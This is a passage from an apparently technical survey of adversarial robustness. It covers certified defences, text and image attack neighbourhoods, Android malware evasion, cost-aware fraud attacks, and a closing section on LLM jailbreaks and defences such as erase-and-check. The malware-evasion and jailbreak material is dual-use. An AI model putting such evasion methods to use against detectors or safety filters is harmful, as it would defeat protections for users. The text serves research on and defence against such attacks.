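| 90% | 6 | 6 | 97.1% |
| 95% | 13 | 13 | 97.8% |
| 97% | 22 | 22 | 97.4% |
| 99% | 68 | 68 | 98.1% |
| 99.5% | 138 | 137 | 96.5% |
| 99.9% | 692 | 688 | 83.7% |

The median radius is at or just below the ceiling in every row, so the deletion rate limits the certificate more than the network's uncertainty does. The network remains surprisingly accurate when it receives only one byte in 200. Deleting 99% of the bytes lowered accuracy more on a second collection of programs, from 98.9% to 86.9%.

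RS-Del reached 91% certified accuracy at a radius of 128 bytes. The ball of that radius around a 10-kilobyte file contains more than 10^606 files. Although 128 bytes is a small part of the file, changes of that size can matter in practice. Huang and colleagues tested a set of hand-written detection rules that look for telltale byte patterns, and found that in 83% of matches, fewer than 128 bytes triggered the rule. An attacker could evade most of those rules with changes inside the certified ball.

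### Certificates for longer texts

Prose tolerates deletion less well than malware does, but longer texts can lose more words and still make sense. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) therefore deletes whole words at a rate that rises with the length of the text. Across four datasets, its two versions increased the mean certified radius by an average of more than 50% compared with CERT-ED and a word-masking method.

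The radii are still small. On Yelp reviews, which the classifier sorts into five ratings, the average radius was 0.75 words with CERT-ED and 0.99 with the simpler version of AdaptDel, counting wrong answers as zero. Standard accuracy was 56.98%, compared with 69.25% for the same model without smoothing.

Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues also report that the median number of certified texts rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude. With a 50,000-word vocabulary, a 134-word review has about 10^7 versions within one word edit, so an increase of that size corresponds to about four more edits.

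Smoothing also takes a lot of computation. AdaptDel runs the classifier 5,000 times per text. In November 2026, Zargarbashi and colleagues proposed replacing most of these runs with a test that takes much less computation and is calibrated on a sample of unaltered inputs. On ImageNet photographs, the test certified 56.11% of images with one run per image, while ordinary smoothing certified 70.06% with 1,950 runs.

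The test that takes less computation has a weaker guarantee, which holds only on average. In this experiment, the guarantee was that at most 5% of inputs would pass the test even though an attacker had changed the answer. It assumes that the starting points come from the same source as the calibration sample, so it does not cover an attacker who searches for one mistake and repeats it.

### Lipschitz bounds

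A *Lipschitz constant* limits how fast a function can change. For a text classifier, let the margin be the score of the predicted class minus the score of its closest rival. If one edit can change the margin by at most G, the Lipschitz constant, then it takes at least m/G edits to reduce a margin of m to zero. With G = 1 and a margin of 2.7, no two edits can change the prediction. The verifier runs the classifier only once, however many strings the ball contains.

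Abad Rocamora and colleagues developed LipsLev, the first method of this kind for Levenshtein distance. Inside the network, a text is a sequence of vectors instead of characters, so they used an extension of edit distance that also compares sequences of vectors. They divided each layer's output by a constant calculated for that layer, which keeps G at 1 or below.

The following table gives percent accuracy on four sets of texts under single-character edits. The exact figures come from testing every string within one edit of the original. The researchers modified the interval method to handle insertions and deletions.

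| Texts | Standard | Exact robust, 1 edit | Interval certificate, 1 edit | LipsLev certificate, 1 edit | LipsLev certificate, 2 edits | Under attack, 2 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 74.80 | 62.07 | 29.10 | 38.80 | 13.93 | 46.47 |
| SST-2 | 69.69 | 45.22 | 19.00 | 18.69 | 1.83 | 26.11 |
| Fake-News | 98.00 | 92.00 | 91.33 | 91.33 | 75.33 | 79.33 |
| IMDB | 69.57 | 61.00 | 47.30 | 28.73 | 6.80 | 52.20 |

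On AG-News, exhaustive testing took 29 seconds per text and LipsLev took about a hundredth of a second. But LipsLev certified only 38.80% of texts at one edit, although the classifier was robust on 62.07%. At two edits, exhaustive testing was too slow, so robust accuracy is known only to be between 13.93% and 46.47%. The Fake-News results look much better, but the researchers tested only 50 texts because the slower methods took so long.

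Limiting the constant also lowers the classifier's standard accuracy. On SST-2 validation data, networks trained with the limit reached 63% to 67%. Similar networks trained without it reached 86% to 89% but had no certified accuracy.

LipsLev also works only for convolutional networks. Most current language models are transformers, which have no finite Lipschitz constant unless modified, and they group characters into tokens before processing the text. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning (2026)*, a July review, covers LipsLev in its account of certificates for text.

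Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues criticise LipsLev for much lower accuracy and weaker guarantees than smoothing. But the radii are hard to compare directly, because LipsLev's are measured in character edits and AdaptDel's in word edits. Misspelling one word in five places takes five character edits but one word edit. Typing a space in the middle of a word takes one character edit but two word edits, since one word changes and another is added.

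### Do synonyms keep the meaning?

Counting changed words ignores what the words mean. Huang and colleagues give the example of "He likes cat", which is one word away from both "He loves cat" and "He hates cat". If the task is to recognise the writer's attitude, a certificate for one changed word forces the classifier to be wrong about at least one of these sentences. *CluCERT (2025)*, a method for certifying large language models, still measures its radius by the number of changed words. To avoid this problem, many researchers let the attacker replace words only with synonyms, which again gives a product set.

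Word-substitution attacks usually use a computer model to decide which words count as synonyms. TextFooler, an attack introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust? (2019)*, accepts a replacement if the two words have similar embeddings and the old and new text have a high enough similarity score from a second model. In the paper's human study, judges rated the similarity of the original and altered texts at 0.91 out of 1 for film reviews and 0.86 for pairs of sentences.

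Morris and colleagues suspected that asking about similarity was misleading, since two sentences can look similar and mean different things. They instead asked judges whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and those of an older attack, GeneticAttack, averaged 2.70, both below the minimum of 4 that the researchers had proposed. In one review, TextFooler had replaced "riveting" with "baffling" and "ride" with "motorbike".

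According to an automatic checker, 50% of TextFooler's altered texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's also had more grammatical errors than the originals. Judges shown a mixture of real and altered film reviews told them apart 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's limits to match human judgement. They raised the minimum similarity between words from 0.5 to 0.9 and between texts to 0.98, and rejected any change that introduced a grammatical error. They kept the same search procedure. The table shows how often the attack fooled BERT and, where the researchers collected ratings, how well judges thought it preserved meaning.

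| Texts | Success before | Success after | Meaning before | Meaning after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Short film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 94.5% | 7.2% | – | – |
| MNLI sentence pairs | 95.1% | 14.8% | – | – |

The limit on word similarity mattered most. Removing it raised the attack success rate back to between 52.9% and 87.1%, while removing the grammar check raised it by less than two percentage points. BERT therefore looks fragile or fairly robust depending on a threshold that earlier papers had set without checking it against human judgement. The lower success rates do not prove robustness, since a better search or a full paraphrase might still succeed.

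Different thresholds had also distorted comparisons between attacks. TextFooler's reported success rate was higher than GeneticAttack's, but it accepted word similarities as low as 0.5, while GeneticAttack required at least 0.75. When Morris and colleagues applied the same limits to both search methods, GeneticAttack's search succeeded slightly more often (12.0% against 10.6% under the strict limits) but needed many more queries.

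Two later studies support this. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification (2021)*, crowdworkers tended to disagree that the new word preserved the meaning, for every attack tested and whether or not they saw the surrounding text. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification (2021)*, adversarial substitutions written by people increased the number of grammatical errors in 34.7% of texts, so human attackers introduce bad grammar as well as automatic ones. This may partly come from the rule that an attacker can replace a word but not rearrange the sentence around it.

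### When the similarity model is wrong

If a model S rates how similar two texts are, and ε is the minimum score, the neighbourhood is

N(x) = all z with S(x, z) ≥ ε

This makes the definition of a permitted change depend on a neural network that can make mistakes. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) describes an attack that changed "Two men are sitting down" to "Two women are standing down". The similarity model rated the new sentence as equivalent. The classifier's task was to determine whether the sentence followed from another one about two bearded men sitting side by side, and it correctly changed its output to contradiction. The usual scoring counts this as a mistake by the classifier.

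Morris calls a text that fools the similarity model a *second-order adversarial example*. Morris searched for these by attacking the similarity model itself, replacing at least three words with their antonyms while keeping the similarity score above ε. A separate attack on classifiers used synonyms. A good similarity model should accept many synonym attacks before it accepts antonym attacks, and Morris measured this with a metric that is higher for better models.

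The Universal Sentence Encoder, which TextFooler uses, scored between 0.383 and 0.730 across nine combinations of classifier and dataset. BERTScore, developed for judging machine-generated text, scored lower in all nine, between 0.290 and 0.590. At any threshold, synonym attacks succeeded more than twice as often as antonym attacks, so Morris concluded that most published adversarial examples may be genuine. But a text with three antonyms is fairly easy to tell from the original. Changing a single word, such as "likes" to "hates", probably fools similarity models more often because it leaves more of the text intact.

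## Changes defined by appearance, function or cost

TextFooler used a similarity model to try to allow any change to a text that preserves its meaning. The numerical size of a change to an image, program or financial record is also a poor guide to whether anyone would notice it, whether the program would still run, or what the change would cost an attacker. Researchers have therefore defined neighbourhoods by these properties. The table compares these neighbourhoods with a norm ball of the usual size.

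| Neighbourhood | Allows, although the norm ball does not | Forbids, although the norm ball does not |
|---|---|---|
| Rotations and shifts | Moving the whole picture by one pixel | Faint noise |
| One colour function | Making every red pixel 25 steps lighter | Changing two pixels of the same colour differently |
| Patches | A bright sticker in one corner | Faint changes across the whole picture |
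| Perceptual distance | Slight warping that people hardly notice | Noise that a perceptual network registers as a large change |
| Learned from examples | Fog, or light from another direction | Noise unlike any variation in the examples |
| Working programs | A large block of unused code | A list of features that no working program has |
| Cost to the attacker | Applying for a loan at another time of day | A slightly better credit score |

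### Rotations and shifts

Suppose the left half of a CIFAR-10 image is black and the right half is white. Moving the picture one pixel to the right turns one column from white to black, which few people would notice. But the column has 32 pixels with three colour values each, so 96 values change by the full 255 steps. The change has size 1 in l-infinity, 9.8 in l2 and 96 in l1, far above the usual budgets of 8/255, 0.5 and 12.

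Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, described such changes with three numbers, an angle θ and a shift (a, b). A pixel at position (u, v), measured from the centre of the image, moves to

(u cos θ − v sin θ + a, u sin θ + v cos θ + b)

A rotation of 30° followed by a shift of 3 pixels to the right moves the pixel at (10, 0) to about (11.7, 5). This position falls between pixels, so the new image blends neighbouring colours. For CIFAR-10, the neighbourhood contains every image made by rotating the original by up to 30° and shifting it by up to 3 pixels in each direction.

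With only three numbers to choose, an attacker can search a grid of 31 angles and 25 shifts, for 775 combinations in total. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent under this search and two others.

| Training | Unaltered | Gradient search | Worst of 10 random tries | All 775 combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.62 | 62.69 | 20.13 | 2.80 |
| Against l-infinity changes | 80.21 | 33.24 | 19.38 | 6.02 |
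| On random rotations and shifts | 90.02 | 85.92 | 79.92 | 58.90 |

Gradient-based attacks, which work well in norm balls, did worse here than ten random guesses. The loss has many small peaks as the angle and shift vary, and the search gets stuck on them. Even the last column gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because an angle between two grid points might cause an error.

Training against l-infinity changes provided almost no protection. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, it lowered accuracy under the grid search to 1.20%, compared with 26.02% for an ordinary network. Engstrom and colleagues also tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a black margin added so that no part of the picture was cut off. Its accuracy still fell from 91.81% to 6.55%, so lost corners do not explain the failures.

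Their best defence trained the model on the worst of ten random transformations of each image. It then classified several randomly transformed copies of each test image and returned the most common answer. This raised accuracy under the grid search to 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet.

### One colour function for the whole image

An l-infinity attacker can make one red pixel lighter and an identical red pixel next to it darker. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, instead required the attacker to apply a single function f to the colour of every pixel:

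z = (f(x₁), f(x₂), …, f(xₙ))

ReColorAdv applies one function to the colour of every pixel, so pixels that start with the same colour end with the same colour, which preserves edges and shading. In exchange for this restriction, the attacker may change each red, green and blue value by up to 0.1, or about 25 steps, roughly three times the usual l-infinity budget. The attack also penalises functions that treat similar colours very differently. A second version uses CIELUV, a way of coding colours in which numerical distance roughly matches the difference people see.

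| Training | Unaltered | ReColorAdv, red-green-blue | ReColorAdv, CIELUV | l-infinity, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.2 | 5.9 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Against l-infinity changes | 84.8 | 74.9 | 50.6 | 30.6 |
| Against ReColorAdv, CIELUV | 88.7 | 43.5 | 45.8 | 5.7 |

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent. Unlike with rotations, l-infinity training helped against recolouring, and it helped more than training against recolouring did. Training against recolouring did not give comparable protection against l-infinity attacks, as the last column shows. Converting images to black and white did not stop the attack, because the attacker can still change brightness. An ordinary network trained on such images fell from 88.3% to 4.1% accuracy under the CIELUV attack.

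Laidlaw and Feizi also proved that combining the two kinds of change allows images that neither allows alone. Take a grey image with two pixels, 0.5 and 0.8. One attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.03, and another may darken or lighten the whole image by up to 10%. An attacker who can do both can darken the image to (0.45, 0.72) and then raise the first pixel to 0.48. The first attacker couldn't produce this image, because the second pixel has changed by 0.08. The second attacker couldn't either, because the pixels have darkened by different percentages, 4% and 10%.

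### Patches

An *adversarial patch* is a small area that the attacker can fill with any pattern, such as a sticker on an object. Let m be a mask that equals 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and let p be the pattern. The altered image, calculated pixel by pixel, is

z = (1 − m) · x + m · p

The neighbourhood for a patch attack contains every image made by placing any pattern at any permitted position. A patch of 5 × 5 pixels fits into a CIFAR-10 image in 28 × 28 = 784 positions and can change 75 colour values by any amount. An l0 ball of radius 75 contains all of these images, but also images with scattered changes that no single patch could produce.

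A patch is usually easy to see, but it belongs in a neighbourhood when the attacker only has to preserve the image's content, as with the pirated boxing match.

### Distances from a perceptual network

Rotations and recolourings are only some of the changes that people overlook. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, wanted a neighbourhood that contains all of them. Since nobody has a formula for human vision, they used LPIPS, a distance that Zhang and colleagues had developed in 2018. It passes both images through a neural network and compares the network's internal activations. If φ(x) is the list of these activations, scaled so that large layers do not dominate, the neighbourhood is

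N(x) = all z with ‖φ(x) − φ(z)‖₂ ≤ ε

This is an l2 ball measured on the network's activations instead of the pixels. It covers most small norm-bounded and spatial changes, but not visible patches.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested how well LPIPS distance matches human perception by showing people an original and an altered photograph for one second each, with a quarter-second gap, and asking whether the two were the same. They used seven kinds of attack at three strengths each. The share of pairs that people called different correlated with the average LPIPS distance (r = 0.94) when the distance was computed from AlexNet's activations. The correlation is between averages for whole attacks, so LPIPS may be much less reliable for a single image.

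The neighbourhood has an irregular shape, and projecting an image back into it is difficult. Their strongest attack therefore maximises the classifier's loss minus a penalty

λ · max(0, ‖φ(x) − φ(z)‖₂ − ε)

The attack uses a penalty that is zero inside the neighbourhood and grows outside it, and adjusts the penalty's weight, λ, until it finds an image within the limit. It reduced the accuracy of every network tested on ImageNet-100, a 100-class part of ImageNet, to 2.4% or less. The most resistant network, which had been trained on perceptual attacks, classified 72.6% of unaltered images correctly. Training on perceptual attacks helped more against other kinds of change, including some not used in training, than against the full perceptual neighbourhood.

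### Sets learned from real variation

Some changes are easy to photograph but hard to describe with a formula. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, collected pairs of images in which one is an altered version of the other, and trained a generator g to reproduce the alterations. The generator takes the original image and a short list of numbers u, called a code, that specifies the change. The neighbourhood contains everything the generator can produce from codes of limited length:

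N(x) = { g(u, x) : ‖u‖₂ ≤ ε }

An attacker searches over codes instead of pixels, so existing l2 attacks and defences, including randomised smoothing, work without much modification.

One experiment used about a thousand real scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions. The network had to label the material at each point. The table gives accuracy in percent, first on real photographs and then under the worst lighting found within the learned set.

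| Training | Real lighting changes | Worst case, ε = 7.35 | Worst case, ε = 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lighting angle | 37.2 | 26.3 | 14.9 |
| All the real photographs | 45.2 | 38.0 | 27.1 |
| Adversarial training in the learned set | 41.7 | 39.4 | 35.4 |

Adversarial training had the best worst-case performance, but simply training on the photographs worked better under real lighting. Someone who expects changing light but no attacker would probably choose to train on the photographs.

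Wong and Kolter also learned a set from twelve kinds of image corruption, such as fog and blur, on CIFAR-10. They first limited attacks to codes of length 3.9 or less, a limit chosen to cover about half of the real corruptions. Adversarial training then gave 66.1% accuracy under attack, compared with 37.2% for training directly on corrupted images. With a limit of 10.2, which covers three quarters of the real corruptions, the figures fell to 55.6% and 17.8%.

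### Errors in the model that defines the set

Perceptual networks and generators can be wrong, like the text similarity models that Morris attacked, and neighbourhoods based on them inherit their mistakes. Some mistakes let in changes that anyone would notice. But if a perceptual network rates two similar images as far apart, the neighbourhood leaves out a change that a real attacker could use, and the classifier looks safer than it is. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) notes that adversarial changes fool both LPIPS and a newer distance called DreamSim.

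One remedy is to make the distance more robust. R-LPIPS is an adversarially trained version of LPIPS, and the 2025 paper builds its distances from adversarially trained versions of CLIP, a model that relates images to text. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because adversarial training needs its own neighbourhood, and someone still has to decide which changes the distance should ignore.

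Another reply is that l2 matches human judgement less well than even the distances from an untrained network, as Laidlaw and colleagues found. Their human study also included images from their own perceptual attacks, so it would have shown if the distance was easy to exploit. This supports LPIPS for the attacks they tried, though a later attack might exploit errors that theirs did not.

Wong and Kolter concede that a learned set lacks the mathematical rigour of a norm ball, and propose testing it on pairs of images that the generator has not seen. For each pair, they look for the member of the set closest to the real altered image. For lighting, the closest members had an average error of 0.006, compared with 0.049 for members picked at random. The test can detect real variation that is missing from the set, but not unrealistic images that are in it. A set containing every possible image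 would pass with no error. Unrealistic images matter because an attacker looks for the most damaging members, which may be unlike any real photograph.

A robustness claim about such a neighbourhood can still be precise, since the fixed network determines exactly which images belong to it. It is uncertain whether these are the images people would accept as unchanged.

### Programs that must still run

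A malware detector usually converts a program into a list of features, such as the permissions it requests. An attacker cannot submit a feature list, only a program. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call the set of real objects the *problem space* and the set of feature lists the *feature space*. They define an attack by the edits it makes to a program, subject to four constraints:

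- *Available transformations*: the attacker can carry out the edits automatically, for example by adding code.
- *Preserved semantics*: the program passes tests showing that it still does what the attacker wants.
- *Plausibility*: a person who inspects the program finds nothing odd.
- *Robustness to preprocessing*: the edits survive routine cleaning, such as the removal of code that never runs.

The neighbourhood of a program contains every edited version that satisfies all four. Let x be the program's features and δ the change the attacker wants to make to them. The edited program has the features

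x + δ + η

The extra term η contains *side-effect features*, which the attacker did not want but had to add to get a working program. Suppose a detector flags any program with a score above zero, and a piece of malware scores 1.0. Adding two features with weights −0.8 and −0.5 would lower the score to −0.3 and evade the detector. If the code that provides them also adds a third feature with weight 0.4, the resulting program scores 0.1 and the attack fails. There may be no working program whose features match the list that the attacker computed.

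Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a successful attack on a program requires a successful attack on its features, provided the feature-space constraints reflect what real programs can do. A successful attack on the features is sufficient if the attacker can also produce every permitted feature change in a working program. This condition rarely holds for software, but its equivalent roughly holds for digital images, where an attacker can set each pixel separately.

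"Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space" tests an attack on Android malware detectors, using a dataset of about 170,000 apps. The attack copies pieces of code from harmless apps into malware and places them behind a condition that is always false, but that analysis tools have difficulty identifying as false. The copied code never runs, so it should not change how the malware behaves, but the detector still counts its features. The attack targets DREBIN, a linear classifier, and Sec-SVM, a hardened version of DREBIN that spreads its weights over more features.

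Every malware app that the tool modified without an error evaded its target detector, whether DREBIN or Sec-SVM. Adding the code took less than 100 seconds in most cases. Evading Sec-SVM required adding more features than evading DREBIN, but the modified apps were about as large and complex. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that counting changed features, as the original tests of Sec-SVM did, overstates its protection.

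The 100% success rate leaves out apps for which the tool failed. It also depends on a weak test of function, which installed each app on an emulator and started it. Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026), in *DroidBreaker*, argue that such tests miss a lot because malware often runs in the background. They found that copying large pieces of code frequently produced apps that could not be built or no longer worked. In one example, adding a single web address this way also brought in a whole class of telephone functions.

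DroidBreaker makes smaller edits, then runs the original and altered apps and compares their logs and their calls to Android's built-in functions. This is better evidence that the edits preserve function, though it covers only the behaviour that the test triggers. The altered apps evaded four detectors at high rates and roughly halved the number of detections on VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many commercial scanners. The detectors are therefore still vulnerable, despite the criticism of earlier attacks.

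Some evaluations still limit the number of features an attacker can change. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes a competition for Android malware detectors with two tracks. In one track, the attacker directly changes up to 100 of about 1.46 million features. In the other, the attacker edits real apps without knowing the model, but can alter at most 100 features. This shared limit keeps the tracks comparable, but a real attacker has no reason to respect it.

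### What a change costs the attacker

For a record of a loan application or a card payment, it is unclear what an unnoticeable change would be. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, give the example of a payment sent from an iPhone instead of an Android phone. A fraudster does not care whether the two look similar, only what it costs to switch. If F(x) is the set of records the attacker could produce and c(x, z) is the cost of changing x into z, the neighbourhood is

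N(x) = all z in F(x) with c(x, z) ≤ ε

When changes are defined by cost, the budget ε is an amount of money. The total cost is the sum of the costs for each changed field, and raising a value may cost more than lowering it.

Their loan data contain a credit score between 0 and 1. An applicant can improve it by paying someone with an excellent record to share a credit account. Kireev and colleagues assume that each such arrangement costs $10,000 and moves the score halfway to 1. Raising it from x to x′ then costs

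10,000 · log₂( (1 − x) / (1 − x′) ) dollars

Going from 0.90 to 0.95 halves the distance to 1, so it takes one arrangement. Changing the time of the application is assumed to cost only $0.10.

| Change | Size as a share of the field's range | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Credit score from 0.90 to 0.95 | 0.05 | $10,000 |
| Credit score from 0.50 to 0.75 | 0.25 | $10,000 |
| Application hour from 3 to 15 | 0.52 | $0.10 |

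An l-infinity ball of radius 0.1 contains only the first change. A budget of $100 allows only the last.

All these prices are hypothetical, although some come from illegal online markets. A defender does not need exact figures, because a model that is robust against an attacker who pays the assumed prices is also robust against one who pays more. But if the assumed prices are too high, the model looks safer than it is.

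In a test on online card payments, the attacker could change the device type for $0.10, the email domain for $0.20 and the type of payment card for $20. With a budget of $10, attacks succeeded in 45.32% of cases on average across three kinds of classifier. The attacker could not afford a new card at that budget, so none of these attacks cost more than $0.30. Raising the budget to $30, enough for all three changes, increased the success rate only to 56.57%.

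A fixed budget ignores what the attacker stands to gain. Nobody would buy a $20 card to make a fraudulent payment of $15, but for a payment of $200 it would leave a profit of $180. If g(x) is the gain and τ is the smallest profit worth the trouble, the limit becomes

c(x, z) ≤ g(x) − τ

Each record then has its own budget, and the most valuable records have the largest neighbourhoods. For adversarial training, Kireev and colleagues replaced these sets with slightly larger l1 balls that weight each field by its cost. On the loan data, training with a fixed budget did little against profit-seeking attackers, and some settings increased their profit. Training with individual budgets worked better against these attackers and about as well against attackers with a fixed budget.

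A simpler defence is to ignore every field the attacker can change, which reduces the attack surface. In a third task, detecting automated Twitter accounts, this lowered standard accuracy only from 77.5% to 77.3%, so a more elaborate defence could offer little improvement. Accuracy fell from 75.5% to 68.5% for card payments, and from 68.0% to 55.6% for loans, where the attacker could change 28 of 33 fields.

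### Records that cannot exist

Restricting attacks to possible records can matter as much as assigning them costs. In a loan record, the monthly instalment has to match the amount, interest rate and term, and the number of open accounts cannot exceed the total number of accounts. A bank's software may reject a record that breaks these rules before it reaches a classifier. In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of enforcing such rules on data from the lender Lending Club.

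When they ran an ordinary attack and discarded the impossible records afterwards, an average of 3.7 successful attacks remained. When they corrected the records during the search and let the attacker change only fields that a borrower controls, an average of 2,832.3 succeeded under the same numerical budget. The l1 attacks with a capped peak showed the same pattern. If a constraint is applied only at the end, the result mostly reflects how badly the search violated it.

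On a set of online payments, correcting invalid records increased the number of usable attacks, while limiting the attacker to fields they control reduced it. A benchmark therefore has to specify both which records can exist and who can change each field.

Zeng and colleagues still limit the size of a change with an l-infinity ball, so their benchmark does not measure whether an attack would be profitable. *CaFA* (2025) presents attacks that account for both costs and database constraints.

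## Allowed inputs for language models and agents

Someone who wants a chatbot to explain how to build a weapon can type anything into an empty text box, whereas a dishonest borrower has to start from a loan record and can change only some of its fields. Chatbots run on large language models, which write their answers one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, and a *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a harmful answer despite this training.

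### No starting point and no correct label

In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues explain why norm balls have no obvious counterpart for language models. Image researchers limit how much an image can be changed because a large change can alter the correct answer. But a chatbot should never give out weapon instructions, whatever the prompt, so there is no reason to exclude any prompt. N(x) is therefore the set of all prompts for every x, as it was for the spammer who writes each advertisement from scratch. A single successful prompt then brings robust accuracy to zero.

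Some researchers think this makes the problem easier, since the model only has to avoid certain outputs and can ignore the context. Rando and colleagues reply that the same dangerous knowledge can take many forms, so it is hard to say what the model must never write. A user can also ask a model to repeat a harmful passage the user supplied, in which case the output is harmful but reveals no new weakness.

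The formula for robust error needs a correct label y, and a chatbot's answer has none. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, write the attacker's aim more generally, as the largest change in output over the allowed inputs:

max over z in N(x) of d( f(x), f(z) )

For a classifier, d is 1 if the two labels differ and 0 otherwise. No standard distance between texts captures whether an answer is harmful, so most researchers ask another language model to judge. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) tested several judges on 2,000 answers they had labelled by hand. The judge they used for their main results agreed with the hand labels 92% of the time but missed 18% of the successful jailbreaks. Another judge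 missed 52%, which would make almost any model look safer than it is.

Attacks are also a weaker test of robustness for language models than for image classifiers. An attacker with no limits can always fool an image classifier, so researchers distrust any defence that seems to survive such an attack. Schwinn and colleagues observed in early 2025 that automated attacks on language models often failed even without limits, while people succeeded by hand. A failed automated attack was therefore poor evidence of robustness.

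Both position papers recommend working on narrower problems with precise definitions. Researchers have tried three substitutes for the missing neighbourhood.

| Limit on the attacker | A guarantee would cover | It would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| A number of tokens added to a harmful request | Every possible addition of that size | The same request in other words |
| How improbable the text may be | Every ordinary-looking prompt, including rewordings | Gibberish, and normal text in some languages |
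| The size of a change to the model's internal activations | Prompts whose activations are close to those of a known request | Prompts whose activations are further away |

### A bounded number of added tokens

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, restore a starting point by assuming that the attacker has a harmful request P and adds tokens to it. If the additions go at the end, the neighbourhood is

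N(P) = { P + α : α has at most l tokens }

where + joins two texts. In a larger set, the attacker can insert one block of tokens anywhere in P. In the largest, the added tokens can be scattered throughout.

Their defence, *erase-and-check*, runs a safety filter on the prompt and on shortened versions of it, and blocks the prompt if the filter labels any of them harmful. Suppose P has 12 tokens, the filter labels P harmful, and the attacker adds three tokens at the end. If the defence erases up to five tokens, it checks all 15 tokens, then the first 14, 13, 12, 11 and 10. The first 12 are P itself, so the defence blocks the prompt. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10^13 ways to choose the three added tokens, and the defence blocks the prompt for all of them.

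The certified accuracy on harmful requests is therefore at least the filter's accuracy on the same requests without additions. That accuracy was 92% when Llama 2, a general language model, served as the filter, and 100% on 120 test requests for DistilBERT, a smaller model trained for the task. These figures hold however many tokens the defence can erase. But a filter that flagged everything would also score 100%, because the measure leaves out the guarantee's drawbacks, which are longer running time and blocked harmless prompts.

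The next table gives the number of texts to check if the defence receives 30 tokens and has to allow for six additions.

| Where the attacker can add tokens | Texts to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 7 |
| In one block anywhere | 166 |
| Scattered anywhere | 768,212 |

For scattered tokens, checking a prompt with DistilBERT took an average of 0.32 seconds for two tokens, 4.59 for four and 28.11 for six. Each check also adds a chance of a false alarm. If a filter wrongly flagged one text in 1,000 and its errors were independent, 166 checks would block 15% of harmless prompts. In practice, errors tend to coincide because the shortened texts resemble one another, but Llama 2's accuracy on harmless prompts still fell faster for insertions than for additions at the end. DistilBERT, which Kumar and colleagues had also trained on shortened harmless prompts, still passed 98.3% of harmless prompts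 when the defence erased blocks of up to 30 tokens.

Erase-and-check's guarantee holds only if the filter recognises the bare request, so it does not cover requests that an attacker has reworded to get past the filter.

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, let the attacker change tokens instead of only adding them. They divide the input into a fixed part, such as the developer's instructions, and a user's part of n tokens, of which the attacker can change R. The defence shows the model k randomly chosen tokens from the user's part, repeats this many times and takes a majority vote on whether to refuse. The probability that a selection contains none of the changed tokens is

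q = C(n − R, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tokens from n. As with random deletion, a winning share of μ can fall to μ − (1 − q), which must stay above one half. If the model sees 10 of 100 tokens at a time and every vote agrees, the certificate covers at most six changes.

Cheng and colleagues print a weaker condition, μ > 1 − q, which does not guarantee a majority. Suppose the user's part has ten tokens, the model sees one at a time, and six of the ten votes are for refusal. The printed condition certifies the refusal against five changes, but an attacker who changes five of the six tokens behind those votes could leave one vote for refusal and nine against. The experiments do not depend on this condition, and in them the defence cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%.

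According to *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025), the certificate for SmoothLLM, an earlier defence, assumes that every jailbreak fails once k of its characters change. Real attacks became gradually less successful as more characters changed, so the paper assumes instead that they fail with some high probability. Both guarantees cover only attacks that behave as assumed, and these may be a small part of the neighbourhood.

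The attacks used in training may not need to be as long as those used in testing. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence from Fu and colleagues that training against added text of one length protects against added text whose length scales with the square of the training length.

### A limit on improbable text

Automated attacks often produce gibberish, which a provider can filter out. Boreiko and colleagues turned such a filter into a neighbourhood that needs no starting point. They counted how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and other text. The estimated probability P(w | v) that token w follows token v is the count of the pair divided by the count of v, with a small correction for pairs that never occur. The *perplexity* of a stretch of eight tokens is the geometric mean of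 1/P over its seven pairs:

( Π 1 / P(wᵢ | wᵢ₋₁) )^(1/7)

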